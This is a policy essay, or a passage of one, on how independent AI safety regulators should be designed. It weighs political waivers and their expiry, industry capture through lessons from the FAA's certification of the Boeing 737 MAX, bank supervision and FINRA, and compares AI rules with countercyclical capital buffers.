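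Publishing the reasons matters as much as publishing the decision. If the Secretary writes that a model's safeguards now stop a particular attack, researchers can test that claim, but they can't test a claim that release serves the national interest.

Waivers should expire, as the British and Canadian directions would. Some American proposals make the safety rules expire instead. In the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As with the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, opponents could have ended the rules just by blocking renewal, whereas supporters of an expiring waiver have to win a vote to extend it.

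Setting an expiry date on a political override is less useful for AI than for interest rates. A central bank can raise rates again when an override ends, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A temporary waiver therefore shouldn't cover the release of weights.

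The strongest protection is to require a second body's consent, provided that the override lapses if that body does nothing. In Britain a Treasury direction lapses unless both Houses approve it. American law on national emergencies instead requires Congress to act to stop the president. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared on the southern border, but he vetoed their resolution, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override him. Emergencies expire after a year, but this has made little difference because the president can renew them alone. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

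### A race as a permanent emergency

A president who wanted to suspend a safety rule because of competition with China could meet most of these conditions. He would gladly announce the waiver publicly. He could cite a rival's new model as a reason that anyone could check, while keeping any intelligence behind it secret. When the waiver expired, the competition would still be going on, so he could use the same reason to renew it. Congress might well agree to the waiver, since few members would want to be blamed for losing to China.

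The announcement could still lose the minister votes, since most voters in Fox's December 2025 poll preferred caution to staying ahead of China. But because Lohmann's cost of overriding is fixed, the decision to override depends only on how much the government gains, not on why it gains. If a Chinese release raises the value of an unsafe American model from 10 to 15, the minister overrules the commissioner just as he would during the attacks on hospitals.

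Her result also depends on large shocks being rare, but rival AI models appear every few months, more often than oil shocks. A developer can also time its release to follow a competitor's and ask for the waiver then, while the public can't cause an oil shock. If the developer expected to get the waiver more than three times in four, it would stop paying for safety in the blocking game.

Each renewal of an AI safety waiver could be harder to get than the last. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 percent. A similar rule for waivers would allow for a real emergency, but a president who called the AI race an emergency every three months would need more and more support from the opposition.

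Congress could also say in the law that a rival's progress is not grounds for a waiver. This would help a little, but an official could describe the same progress as a threat to national security, and courts rarely question such claims.

Limiting who may use the model, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, would probably work better. If a waiver covers only named users, the developer might earn 1 from the model instead of 8, less than the 6 it earns from a safe model it can sell to everyone. It would then keep paying for safety even if it expected a waiver every time. The armed forces would lose little, because both the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act already exempt much of their use. A government whose aim was to help its companies win customers abroad would gain nothing from such a waiver and would have to ask the legislature to change the rule.

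## Does insulation from voters expose regulators to industry?

A commissioner who can resist a president may still give in to the companies she regulates. One theory is that insulation from politicians also protects her from companies, because companies gain influence mainly through politicians, who want donations and jobs for their districts. The rival theory is that politicians who answer to voters are the main check on companies. Without that check, the regulator would still depend on the industry for information and staff, and sometimes for money.

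### Buying influence from politicians

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry buys from the governing party with votes and money. In return, the state can subsidise the industry, keep out its competitors or fix its prices. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states where more farmers had trucks, and lower where railways mostly carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks.

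If industry gets favorable regulation through politicians, it gains less by influencing them when they can't command the regulator. But companies can still influence the law that establishes the regulator. If a few large developers persuaded Congress to write rules that only they could afford to follow, insulation would make those rules harder to correct.

Many warnings about capture in AI concern established firms, which can gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades. It expects more trouble from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and health care providers. An AI commission that gave in to these groups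 would be too strict for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Paying an inspector to keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) presents a model in which industry makes its deal with the agency instead of the legislature. Congress wants to regulate a monopoly well but doesn't know its true costs. An agency investigates and sometimes learns them. It can hide evidence but can't invent it. A company with low costs earns more if Congress never finds out, so it has reason to reward the agency for staying silent.

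The same can happen with AI. Suppose a developer would earn 8 from releasing a model with a dangerous flaw, and nothing if the inspector reports it. The developer would pay up to 8 for her silence. Bribery is illegal, so the reward has to be something like a well-paid job two years later. If every 4 the developer spends this way is worth only 1 to the inspector, its best offer is worth 2 to her, and a bonus of slightly more than 2 for each reported flaw would be enough to make her report it.

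Congress can also reduce how much a developer loses when a flaw is reported. If a report only forces the developer to repair the model at a cost of 3, the best offer is worth 0.75 to the inspector. Laffont and Tirole found that reducing what companies stand to gain is the natural response to the threat of collusion, but in their model it also gives the company less reason to cut its costs. In the AI version, it gives the developer less reason to build a safe model at a cost of 2. If a report blocks the model, the developer will pay for safety as long as the agency reports more than one flaw in four, but if a report leads only to a repair, the agency has to report more than two in three.

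Laffont and Tirole concluded that an interest group has more power over an agency when it benefits from Congress's ignorance. A developer can pay an inspector to hide a safety flaw, but a safety group has no reason to pay for disclosure, because an honest inspector will report the flaw anyway.

In this model, insulation can help or harm. A fixed term and a secure budget stop a minister from punishing an inspector who embarrasses a friendly company. They also make it harder for Congress to keep her honest by rewarding her for reporting flaws or punishing her for hiding them.

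### Evidence from electricity and banking

American states regulate similar electricity companies in different ways, so researchers can compare the results. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Clare Leaver (2009) matched state utility commissions with the companies they regulated and found that where commissioners served longer terms, they reviewed prices more often and households paid lower bills. Leaver argues that officials want to avoid criticism, that companies earning too much complain loudly about reviews, and that officials on short terms have more to fear from these complaints.

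Her result suggests that insulation weakens the industry's influence. Besley and Coate found that bills are lower where voters elect regulators, which suggests the opposite. Both findings could be true if companies work through the governors who appoint commissioners, since long terms and direct elections each weaken a governor's control over them. Neither study tests this explanation.

The best evidence from banking comes from a rule that makes federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient, more banks failed. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Instead, the states gave more weight to the local economy, and some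 had fewer resources. This supports the first theory, because the regulator further from local interests was stricter.

Legal independence does not guarantee distance from the industry, however. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Martino Maggetti, 2007) compared how independent 16 West European regulators were in practice from politicians and from the companies they regulated. It found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

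### Officials who leave for the industry

Regulators often take jobs in the industries they regulated. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied this "revolving door" among lawyers at the SEC, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) among bank supervisors, and Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) among patent examiners.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | 336 SEC lawyers on 284 civil accounting cases, 1990–2007 | Lawyers who later joined private firms generally enforced the law harder, with some signs of leniency among those based in Washington |
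| Lucca and colleagues | Careers of about 35,000 bank supervisors | More supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which doesn't suggest that they traded leniency for jobs |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | US patent examiners, some of whom joined firms that file patents | Examiners approved their future employers' applications roughly 10 percentage points more often |

These results differ partly because some kinds of work are easier for outsiders to judge. An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case in court shows future employers her skill. A patent examiner who approves a weak application attracts little attention, and the firm that filed it is grateful.

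An AI tester who publishes the flaws she finds builds a reputation that any developer would value. If her results stay secret, only the company she tested knows how strict she was. CAISI's silence since June therefore matters for the risk of capture as well as for what the public knows.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

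The FAA has relied on company engineers to help certify aircraft for decades because it can't employ enough of its own. The FAA used to choose these engineers, and they reported to it. A 2005 rule let companies choose and manage them instead. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by late 2016.

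During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who assessed the system did not have full information about it. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The FAA had too few people to find the evidence that Boeing hid.

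The FAA had very little insulation, so insulation was not to blame. The agency belongs to the Transportation Department, and the president can dismiss its head at will. Congress had also pushed it to delegate more, most recently in a law that took effect 24 days before the first crash, and the aviation industry had lobbied for that change. Companies therefore used politicians to weaken the regulator, as Stigler's theory predicts.

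Protecting the FAA from politicians would not have been enough. An independent FAA would still have had to follow the laws on delegating certification work to manufacturers, and it would have known no more about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request in a dispute over protecting the plane's rudder cables. The committee cited no order from the president in that dispute.

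### Few developers and scarce testers

An AI regulator would deal with even fewer companies than the FAA does, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the risk of capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They counted a policy as captured only if it resulted from industry influence and harmed the public interest.

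Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that shut out competitors. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, for example by talking about a race with China, and experts in nine mentioned companies' control of information, usually by withholding it. One expert compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, because few credible experts were outside the industry or would refuse a job in it.

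These opinions come from a small group, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The United States also had no frontier AI regulator to capture in early 2024, so the interviews are better evidence about lobbying than about inspection.

Later studies are larger but still measure influence indirectly. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found 249 cases fitting patterns of capture in 100 news stories about four AI events between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count includes companies' attempts to influence policy whether or not they succeeded.

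*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of potential US rules and requests for information about AI. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, although other scholars had warned that companies could overwhelm officials with technical material. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies control what officials know.

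But a company that wants to keep officials ignorant, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would also cite little. Companies can also make their case through trade associations, which cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues see this as a possible division of labour.

CAISI has few defences against either politicians or the industry. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so the entire budget would pay for about ten.

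People also move in both directions between government institutes and the labs. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before leading safety work at CAISI's predecessor, whose first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* reports that government service mostly reinforced the existing careers of the 27 former federal chief AI officers studied. But those officials mainly manage how agencies use AI and don't decide whether a company may release a model.

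In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If they are right, political pressure removed a former industry researcher for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest.

Most of the known pressure on CAISI has come from the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, but OpenAI had asked for CAISI to have more money and support. Elected politicians have tried to counter this pressure. In June, Senator Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking about the halt to CAISI's publications (Office of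 Senator Budd, 2026), and Khanna, a Democrat, asked about it in August. CAISI was still not publishing in November.

### When the industry pays

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency that also covers competition and data protection. Such an agency would deal with many more companies, so it would get a smaller share of its information from a few developers.

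FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was an industry body that failed to police its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed in public price data that dealers in many Nasdaq shares avoided certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC censured the NASD for its failure in 1996, and the reforms that followed gave the public a majority on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies. A balanced board therefore needs protection in statute to last.

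The SEC is moving the other way on a system that tracks share trading. In November it proposed to take control of the system from FINRA and the stock exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC cited unwieldy governance and rising costs, not industry capture.

Fees are more dangerous when a few companies pay most of them. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of the office's income before failing in 2008. If four AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally, each would pay a quarter. The levy on computing power that Thomas proposes would spread the cost more widely. He also proposes that Congress set minimum and maximum rates, so that companies could not deprive the regulator of funding.

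Fees can also come with conditions. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 in return for target dates for decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before those deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of their data. OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI could create similar pressure. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

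### Remedies and their costs

Funding the regulator from taxes removes the companies' leverage but leaves the regulator open to pressure from the politicians who set its budget. A levy fixed by statute, with a minimum rate, gives both companies and politicians less control. It doesn't solve the staffing problem unless the law also allows salaries close to the industry's.

Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining the industry for a time after they leave office, make the promise of a job less valuable. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that utility commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to move to private jobs, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. A ban would cost AI officials more than it costs utility commissioners. If an engineer could earn $1 million a year at a developer but only $200,000 elsewhere, a one-year ban would cost her $800,000.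 The agency could pay part of her salary during the ban, or limit the ban to companies whose models she had tested. But the field is so small that she might soon have tested every large developer's models.

A developer gains less from an inspector's silence when outsiders can check the regulator's work. If independent researchers have an even chance of finding the flaw, the developer's average gain from her silence falls from 8 to 4, and the value to her of its best offer falls from 2 to 1. The law could enable such checks by giving outsiders access to models and the right to demand an investigation or challenge a waiver in court. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and civil society groups would use these rights to bring in evidence. But companies and groups with other aims could also use them to delay decisions, and some tests are too dangerous to open to everyone.

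The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* highlights calls, made in campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, for binding rules on contact between officials and industry. A public register of meetings would be an inexpensive first step and would show outsiders when a company had met a minister or the regulator shortly before a favourable decision.

A second regulator also makes it harder for companies to buy silence, provided that both regulators examine the same model. But overlap can weaken supervision if companies can choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, the year before it nearly collapsed. Overlap also fails when one regulator accepts the other's work. European authorities largely relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX before the crashes, and did their own detailed review only afterwards.

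The evidence favours insulating an AI regulator from ministers while keeping it open to outside scrutiny. Longer terms for regulators and greater distance from local interests were associated with stricter regulation of electricity companies and banks. The Boeing case shows that a regulator also needs its own experts, since an independent regulator without them would still have missed the change to MCAS.

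### Testing the two theories

Researchers could repeat the patent study with AI testers by comparing how often testers approve models from companies that later hire them with how often they approve models from other companies. This would take a long time, because detecting a difference between approval rates of 70 and 80 percent would require about 300 decisions in each group, and developers release far fewer frontier models than that each year.

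A rotation like the one for bank examiners would produce useful evidence sooner. Congress could assign two teams to test the same models, one funded by the public and the other by industry fees, and compare the flaws they reported. If both teams had equal skills and access, but the industry-funded team repeatedly missed flaws that the public team found, the fees would probably be the cause.

Comparing a protected testing body with one that a minister controls would test whether insulation itself helps. If the protected body reported more flaws, especially in models from companies close to the government, that would support the first theory. If both missed flaws that outside researchers found in the same models, the more likely explanation would be their shared dependence on the developers.

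## Do financial stability regulators hold firm in a boom?

An AI safety regulator would have to impose obvious burdens to prevent a disaster, and if it succeeded, the public would not see what it had prevented. Central bankers also impose unpopular burdens, but the public can judge them by the monthly inflation figure. The closest tested parallel is macroprudential policy, which is regulation meant to keep the whole financial system stable, for instance by raising banks' capital requirements in a boom. Banking crises are so rare that a regulator can go a whole career without learning whether a restriction was worthwhile.

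### The punch bowl

William McChesney Martin, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1951 to 1970, gave the best-known description of restraining a boom. In early August 1955 the Federal Reserve raised the discount rate, which it charges banks for loans, to 2 percent, and slightly higher in Cleveland, according to Reierson (1955), a New York banker. On 19 October, in a speech to the New York Group of the Investment Bankers Association, Martin (1955) compared the Federal Reserve to a chaperone who had the punch bowl removed "just when the party was really warming up".

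Martin often gets the credit for the punch bowl image, but the Cato Institute's *Martin's Punch Bowl Speech* points out that he attributed it to an unnamed writer. He also told the bankers that policymakers "don't expect you to applaud", because a precaution that hurt nobody would be useless. According to Equitable Growth's *Today's economic history*, he said in the same speech that the Federal Reserve Act protected monetary policy from private interests as well as political ones.

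### A capital buffer, step by step

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, agreed on the Basel III standards. These include a countercyclical capital buffer, which regulators raise in good times and release in bad ones. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, and the amount required is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company might count in full towards those assets, and a safe mortgage for about a third of its value.

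Take a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets, and leave out the extra requirements that large banks face.

1. In an ordinary year, the bank must have capital of 4.5 as a minimum and another 2.5 as a permanent buffer, for a total of 7.
2. Lending booms, and the regulator sets the countercyclical buffer at 2 percent. The bank usually has a year to reach 9, by keeping profits or selling shares.
3. A recession comes and the bank loses 2, which leaves it with 7. If the requirement stayed at 9, the rules would limit its dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses. To escape those limits without new capital, it would have to shrink its assets to about 78, because 7 is 9 percent of 78.
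4. The regulator cuts the buffer to zero, with immediate effect. The bank needs only 7 again, so it can keep lending.

A bank that entered the recession with 7 would come out with 5, and releasing a buffer that nobody had built would not help.

The buffer costs the bank little in the boom. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and lenders accept 4 percent, replacing 2 of debt with 2 of capital costs 0.12 a year for every 100 of assets. But waiting another three months to raise the buffer also seems to do almost no harm, and a regulator can reach that conclusion every quarter until the boom ends.

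### Which countries used the buffer

In *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (2017), Rochelle Edge of the Federal Reserve and Nellie Liang of the Brookings Institution studied who controls such tools in 58 countries. They counted 41 financial stability committees, which usually bring together the central bank, the bank supervisor and the finance ministry. Only two could order countercyclical measures, and 11 could issue "comply or explain" directions, which require an agency to act or explain why it won't.

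*Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) later counted 47 committees, up from 12 before the crisis. It rated 13 as strong, based on whether a committee had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting process and tools for action. By May 2019 only 14 of the 58 countries had used the buffer. Countries with the strongest committees were about three times as likely to use it as those with the weakest, and they responded more to fast credit growth.

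Countries had a 45 to 50 percent probability of using the buffer if a committee or the finance ministry set it, or if a committee formally advised on it. That was about three times the probability where the existing bank regulator set it, even if that regulator was an independent agency. This complicates the argument for insulation, which would keep such decisions away from ministers. Edge and Liang suspect the gap arises because a body that receives a new power has to set up a new process for assessing the whole system, while a bank regulator is used to checking banks one at a time. They doubt that ministers are especially strict.

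Committees with four or more member agencies were less likely to act than a single agency, probably because they found it harder to agree. The type of rule also mattered. Stronger committees made no difference to how countries applied the extra capital requirement for the largest banks, which follows a formula that Basel III largely fixes.

These results come from a few years without a global crisis, and Edge and Liang do not judge whether raising the buffer was the right decision. They controlled for how badly each country had suffered in 2008, but countries that wanted to act may still have designed stronger committees for that reason. Most governments apparently did not have this motive, since related research by Edge and Liang found that countries gave little weight to a body's ability to act and a lot to politics, including reluctance to give more power to central banks that were already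 independent.

The Federal Reserve's *Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2016) explained how its board would set the buffer in the United States. The board's members have the strongest legal protection of any American regulators, but in 2019, well into an economic expansion, they left the buffer at zero. When the pandemic arrived a year later, they had no buffer to release.

### Before an election

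*Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) examines 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014, focusing on capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, such as mortgages and consumer credit. Countries raised these requirements about 50 times, but never in the quarter just before an election. If elections had made no difference, about three of the increases would have fallen in those quarters.

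Before elections, regulators put off tightening the rules but rarely loosened them. The effect was more than twice as strong in credit booms, when tightening would have been most useful. It was large before close elections and almost absent before predictable ones. Müller found little sign that regulators caught up afterwards, though he urges caution about this finding. He also reran the analysis 1,000 times with invented election dates for each country, and fewer than 1 percent of the runs produced as strong a result.

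His evidence suggests that politicians were trying to please voters rather than banks. The pattern was no stronger where a few banks dominated the market or where banks had former politicians on their boards. It was clearest for mortgages and consumer loans, and he found much less evidence of it in general capital requirements, which are closer to the countercyclical buffer.

Independence did not help as the theory of central banking would predict. In Müller's sample, independent central banks resisted the temptation to loosen monetary policy before elections, but their independence made little difference to macroprudential rules. Committees that could implement policy themselves avoided the pattern. He suggests several reasons for the difference:

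- A limit on mortgages has obvious losers, while a higher interest rate affects everyone.
- Governments can undo a limit in other ways. Before Ireland's 2007 election, at the height of a housing boom, the government promised first-time buyers a cut in the tax on home purchases.
- "Financial stability" is a vague goal, which makes it harder to defend an unpopular decision.

By another of his measures, however, the pattern seemed to disappear where bank supervisors were politically independent, though that result was statistically weak. The abstract of the published version, *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Müller, 2023), does not mention central bank independence but still reports a stronger pattern where regulators have close ties to politicians.

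Müller's finding may be fragile. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, reproduced the results and found that they held under different methods. But the pattern disappeared when they added newer data, and they suspect that it rested on too few policy changes. Elections may have delayed some decisions before 2014, but this evidence is not a safe basis for predicting how an AI regulator would behave.

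### The Bank of England's record

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the British buffer itself. A Treasury official attends its meetings but cannot vote.

| Date of decision | Buffer | Timing and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Raised from 0 to 0.5% | Due to start in March 2017 |
| July 2016 | Back to 0 | After the Brexit referendum, before the increase had started |
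| June 2017 | 0.5% | From June 2018 |
| November 2017 | 1% | From November 2018 |
| December 2019 | 2% | Due to start in December 2020 |
| March 2020 | Cut from 1% to 0 | Immediately, because of the pandemic; the rise to 2% never started |
| December 2021 | 1% | From December 2022 |
| July 2022 | 2% | From July 2023 |

The committee said that the 2016 release would free £5.7 billion of capital, enough to support up to £150 billion of lending. The severe downturn it feared did not come, and it raised the buffer again within a year. It also rebuilt the buffer after the pandemic, so its emergency measures were not permanent. Two of the increases came within three weeks after a general election. That fits Müller's pattern, although British public bodies generally avoid major announcements during campaigns, and the committee did act after the elections.

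The committee regards 2 percent as the normal setting when risks are neither high nor low. It can therefore build protection without first recognising a boom. It kept the buffer there in December 2025 because household and company debt was low, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025). It did the same in March 2026 although global risks had increased, and again in July, as A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported.

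The overall level of capital has been less stable. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for the whole banking system from about 14 percent of risk-weighted assets to 13, according to LBC's *Bank of England to loosen post-financial crisis capital rules for banks* (2025). This benchmark includes requirements that the example above leaves out. The committee said the change should give banks more confidence to lend. But in the same report it said that risks had increased during 2025 and pointed to stretched share prices in businesses exposed to AI, according to TechRound's *Bank of England lowers capital requirement*.

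Ritchie and Surane's *BOE to review bank capital rules for first time since 2019* reports that the review began after officials concluded that banks had kept an adequate cushion for much of the past decade. This record is weak evidence that a smaller cushion would be enough. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 4 percent, a country has about a 66 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, it has about an 82 percent chance. A decade without a crisis therefore does little to distinguish a risky system from one that is twice as safe, and frontier AI has an even shorter record.

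### Trading rules that waited for Washington

One part of Basel III, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, changes how banks calculate the capital they need for the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The EU applied the rest of Basel III from 1 January 2025 but postponed the trading rules to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* explains that delays in other major jurisdictions could have put EU banks at a disadvantage.

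The United States was the main concern. It proposed its own version of the international standard again on 19 March 2026, with some departures and no start date, according to a Council of the EU document. Britain planned to apply one part of the standard in 2027 and another in 2028.

By then the Commission had used up the two years of delay that EU law allowed. On 4 June 2026 it adopted a measure that keeps the January 2027 start but adds a multiplier, which until the end of 2029 offsets any increase in the capital banks need for trading, according to AFME (2026), a bank lobby group that supported the decision. If a bank needs capital of 10 under the old rules and 14 under the new ones, multiplying 14 by about 0.71 brings it back to 10. The measure still had to go to Parliament and the Council, which could object.

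The Commission obeyed the legal limit on delay and did not postpone the rules a third time, but it suspended their effect instead. A legislature that sets a final deadline for an AI rule should therefore also restrict officials' power to adjust what the rule requires. The suspended rules cover trading, where banks compete for the same clients all over the world, whereas a German mortgage customer will rarely turn to a bank in New York. Developers sell access to the same AI models in many countries, so AI safety rules face the kind of competition that delayed the trading rules.

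### The comparison with AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that frontier AI governance, like bank regulation before 2008, does not ensure that anyone acts on a risk once it is discovered, and that reviewing models one at a time can miss dangers that build up across the industry. He proposes an early warning and response system for the models that developers use internally, for example in their own research.

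A hypothetical example shows why the second gap matters. Suppose five developers each use a monitoring system that has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain kind of attack. All five would miss it once in 100,000 cases if their systems fail independently, but once in ten if they all use the same system. A regulator who approved each developer separately would see a 10 percent risk in both situations.

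Mehta believes that post-2008 reforms have addressed these gaps in banking. Edge and Liang's figures make that look optimistic. Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, also doubt that the change in approach was as fundamental as is commonly believed. Banking's experience with industry-run rules is another warning, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* lists overreliance on self-regulation among the mistakes to avoid.

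Financial regulators have started to comment on AI rules. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He was concerned that AI could damage the financial system, and was not proposing that AI regulators copy bank regulators.

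The comparison is weakest on measurement. Basel III gives regulators a guide based on the ratio of a country's total private credit to its GDP. The guide suggests no buffer until the ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and the full 2.5 percent once it is 10 points above. Between those limits,

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8.

If credit is normally 150 percent of GDP and rises to 158 percent, the guide suggests a buffer of about 1.9 percent. Economists could design the guide because they had data from many past crises. International Monetary Fund researchers have counted about 150 banking crises between 1970 and 2017. AI has no agreed measure of danger and no record of disasters to test one against.

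Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that fast credit growth made countries more likely to raise the buffer, but that the credit-to-GDP gap, the official guide, had no significant effect. Even with an official indicator, banking regulators evidently used their own judgement, and an AI regulator would have to do so with much less information.

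Bank capital rules and AI safety rules also work differently in an emergency. Capital is a reserve, and the policy is designed to release it in a crisis. An AI developer can't build up a reserve of safety tests to use later, and after a serious accident a government would normally want stricter rules. The Bank of England's releases are therefore a poor precedent for an AI waiver, although its practice of restoring the buffer afterwards is a good one.

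A 2 percent buffer makes lending slightly more expensive for every bank, while blocking a model can take away one company's main product. That company has much more reason to fight than a bank does, and it can claim that the regulator has singled it out. An AI regulator might find it easier to gradually raise an industry-wide requirement, such as the length of testing or the number of staff who monitor a model. Automatic penalties like the dividend limits would also spare officials a separate fight over each breach.

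The voters in Müller's study wanted easier mortgages, whereas most Americans in recent polls want AI developers to slow down. An AI regulator may therefore face less pressure before an election than a mortgage regulator does. That could change if millions of people came to depend on a particular model for their work, because blocking its successor would then affect them almost as directly as a limit on home loans affects borrowers.

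Countries also share minimum standards for bank capital. Basel III is not a treaty and nobody can force a country to follow it, but it gave the EU a standard to adopt and a way to describe how far others had fallen short. The countercyclical buffer is also designed so that banks don't lose domestic customers to foreign rivals with lower requirements. When Britain sets its buffer at 2 percent, foreign banks from countries that follow the standard must apply it to their British loans. A bank with 60 percent of its loans in Britain and the rest in countries with no buffer would need a buffer of 1.2 percent.

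No international agreement sets a similar floor for testing frontier models. A country can apply its rules to every model sold on its territory, as the EU does, which protects domestic developers from laxer competitors at home. This doesn't protect them in other markets or stop a rival state from using its own models for military purposes. The trading rules suggest even an agreed floor would come under pressure if the largest economy held back. Still, the EU kept most of Basel III without waiting for the United States, which is better than having no standard.

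Edge and Liang don't discuss AI, but their work on committees probably carries over to it more easily than the capital rules do. A committee of many departments that could only discuss AI risks would be unlikely to restrain anyone in a boom. A smaller body that could vote and require an agency to comply or explain would have a better chance, even if a minister sat on it. The Bank of England's normal setting is also worth copying. If strict testing is the default, a regulator with no reliable measure of danger can act without proving that a boom has become dangerous, and officials have to give reasons for relaxing the tests. The law would need to protect the default itself, since the Bank lowered its benchmark without changing the buffer.
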